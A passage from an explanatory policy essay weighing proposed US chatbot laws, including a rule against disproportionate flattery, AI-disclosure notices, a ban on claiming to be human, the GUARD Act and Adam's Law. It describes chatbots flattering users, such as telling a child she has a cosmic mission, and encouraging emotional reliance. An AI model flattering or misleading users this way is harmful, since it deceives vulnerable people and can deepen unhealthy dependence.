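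Free speech is a more difficult objection, because a rule against disproportionate praise requires a state to judge what a chatbot writes, and no higher court has decided how far the US Constitution protects such text. The trade group NetChoice is already challenging California's mental health warnings for social media as compelled speech, as Law360 reports in *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend, because it states an undisputed fact. A ban on claiming to be human should also be easier to defend, because it resembles ordinary rules against deceiving customers.

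The flattery rule is also vague. Human reviewers in the chat-log study barely agreed on whether a chatbot had ascribed grand significance to a user, and companies and courts may have the same difficulty applying the rule's phrase "disproportionate to the context". Some cases will be clear, such as a chatbot telling a child she has a cosmic mission, but a cautious company might also train its chatbot not to encourage a child who has done well.

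A ban like the GUARD Act's could also harm isolated teenagers who confide only in a chatbot, by removing that contact without providing a counsellor. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. Supporters can reply that the ban targets companions rather than all chatbots, but that boundary would be hard to draw because teenagers also use general assistants for company. Adam's Law lets children keep using chatbots but restricts encouraging them to rely on one for emotional support. This seems a better compromise, provided companies don't respond by excluding all minors to save money.

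The evidence for reminders is weak. A plain AI notice had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, and even a user who suspects flattery can be misled. That experiment tested a banner on adults, so a message that interrupts a child at midnight might work better. But the three-hour interval is so long that even the heaviest user in the month-long ChatGPT experiment would probably never have seen a reminder. If the law had existed and Allan Brooks had been a minor in California, he might have seen about four a day.
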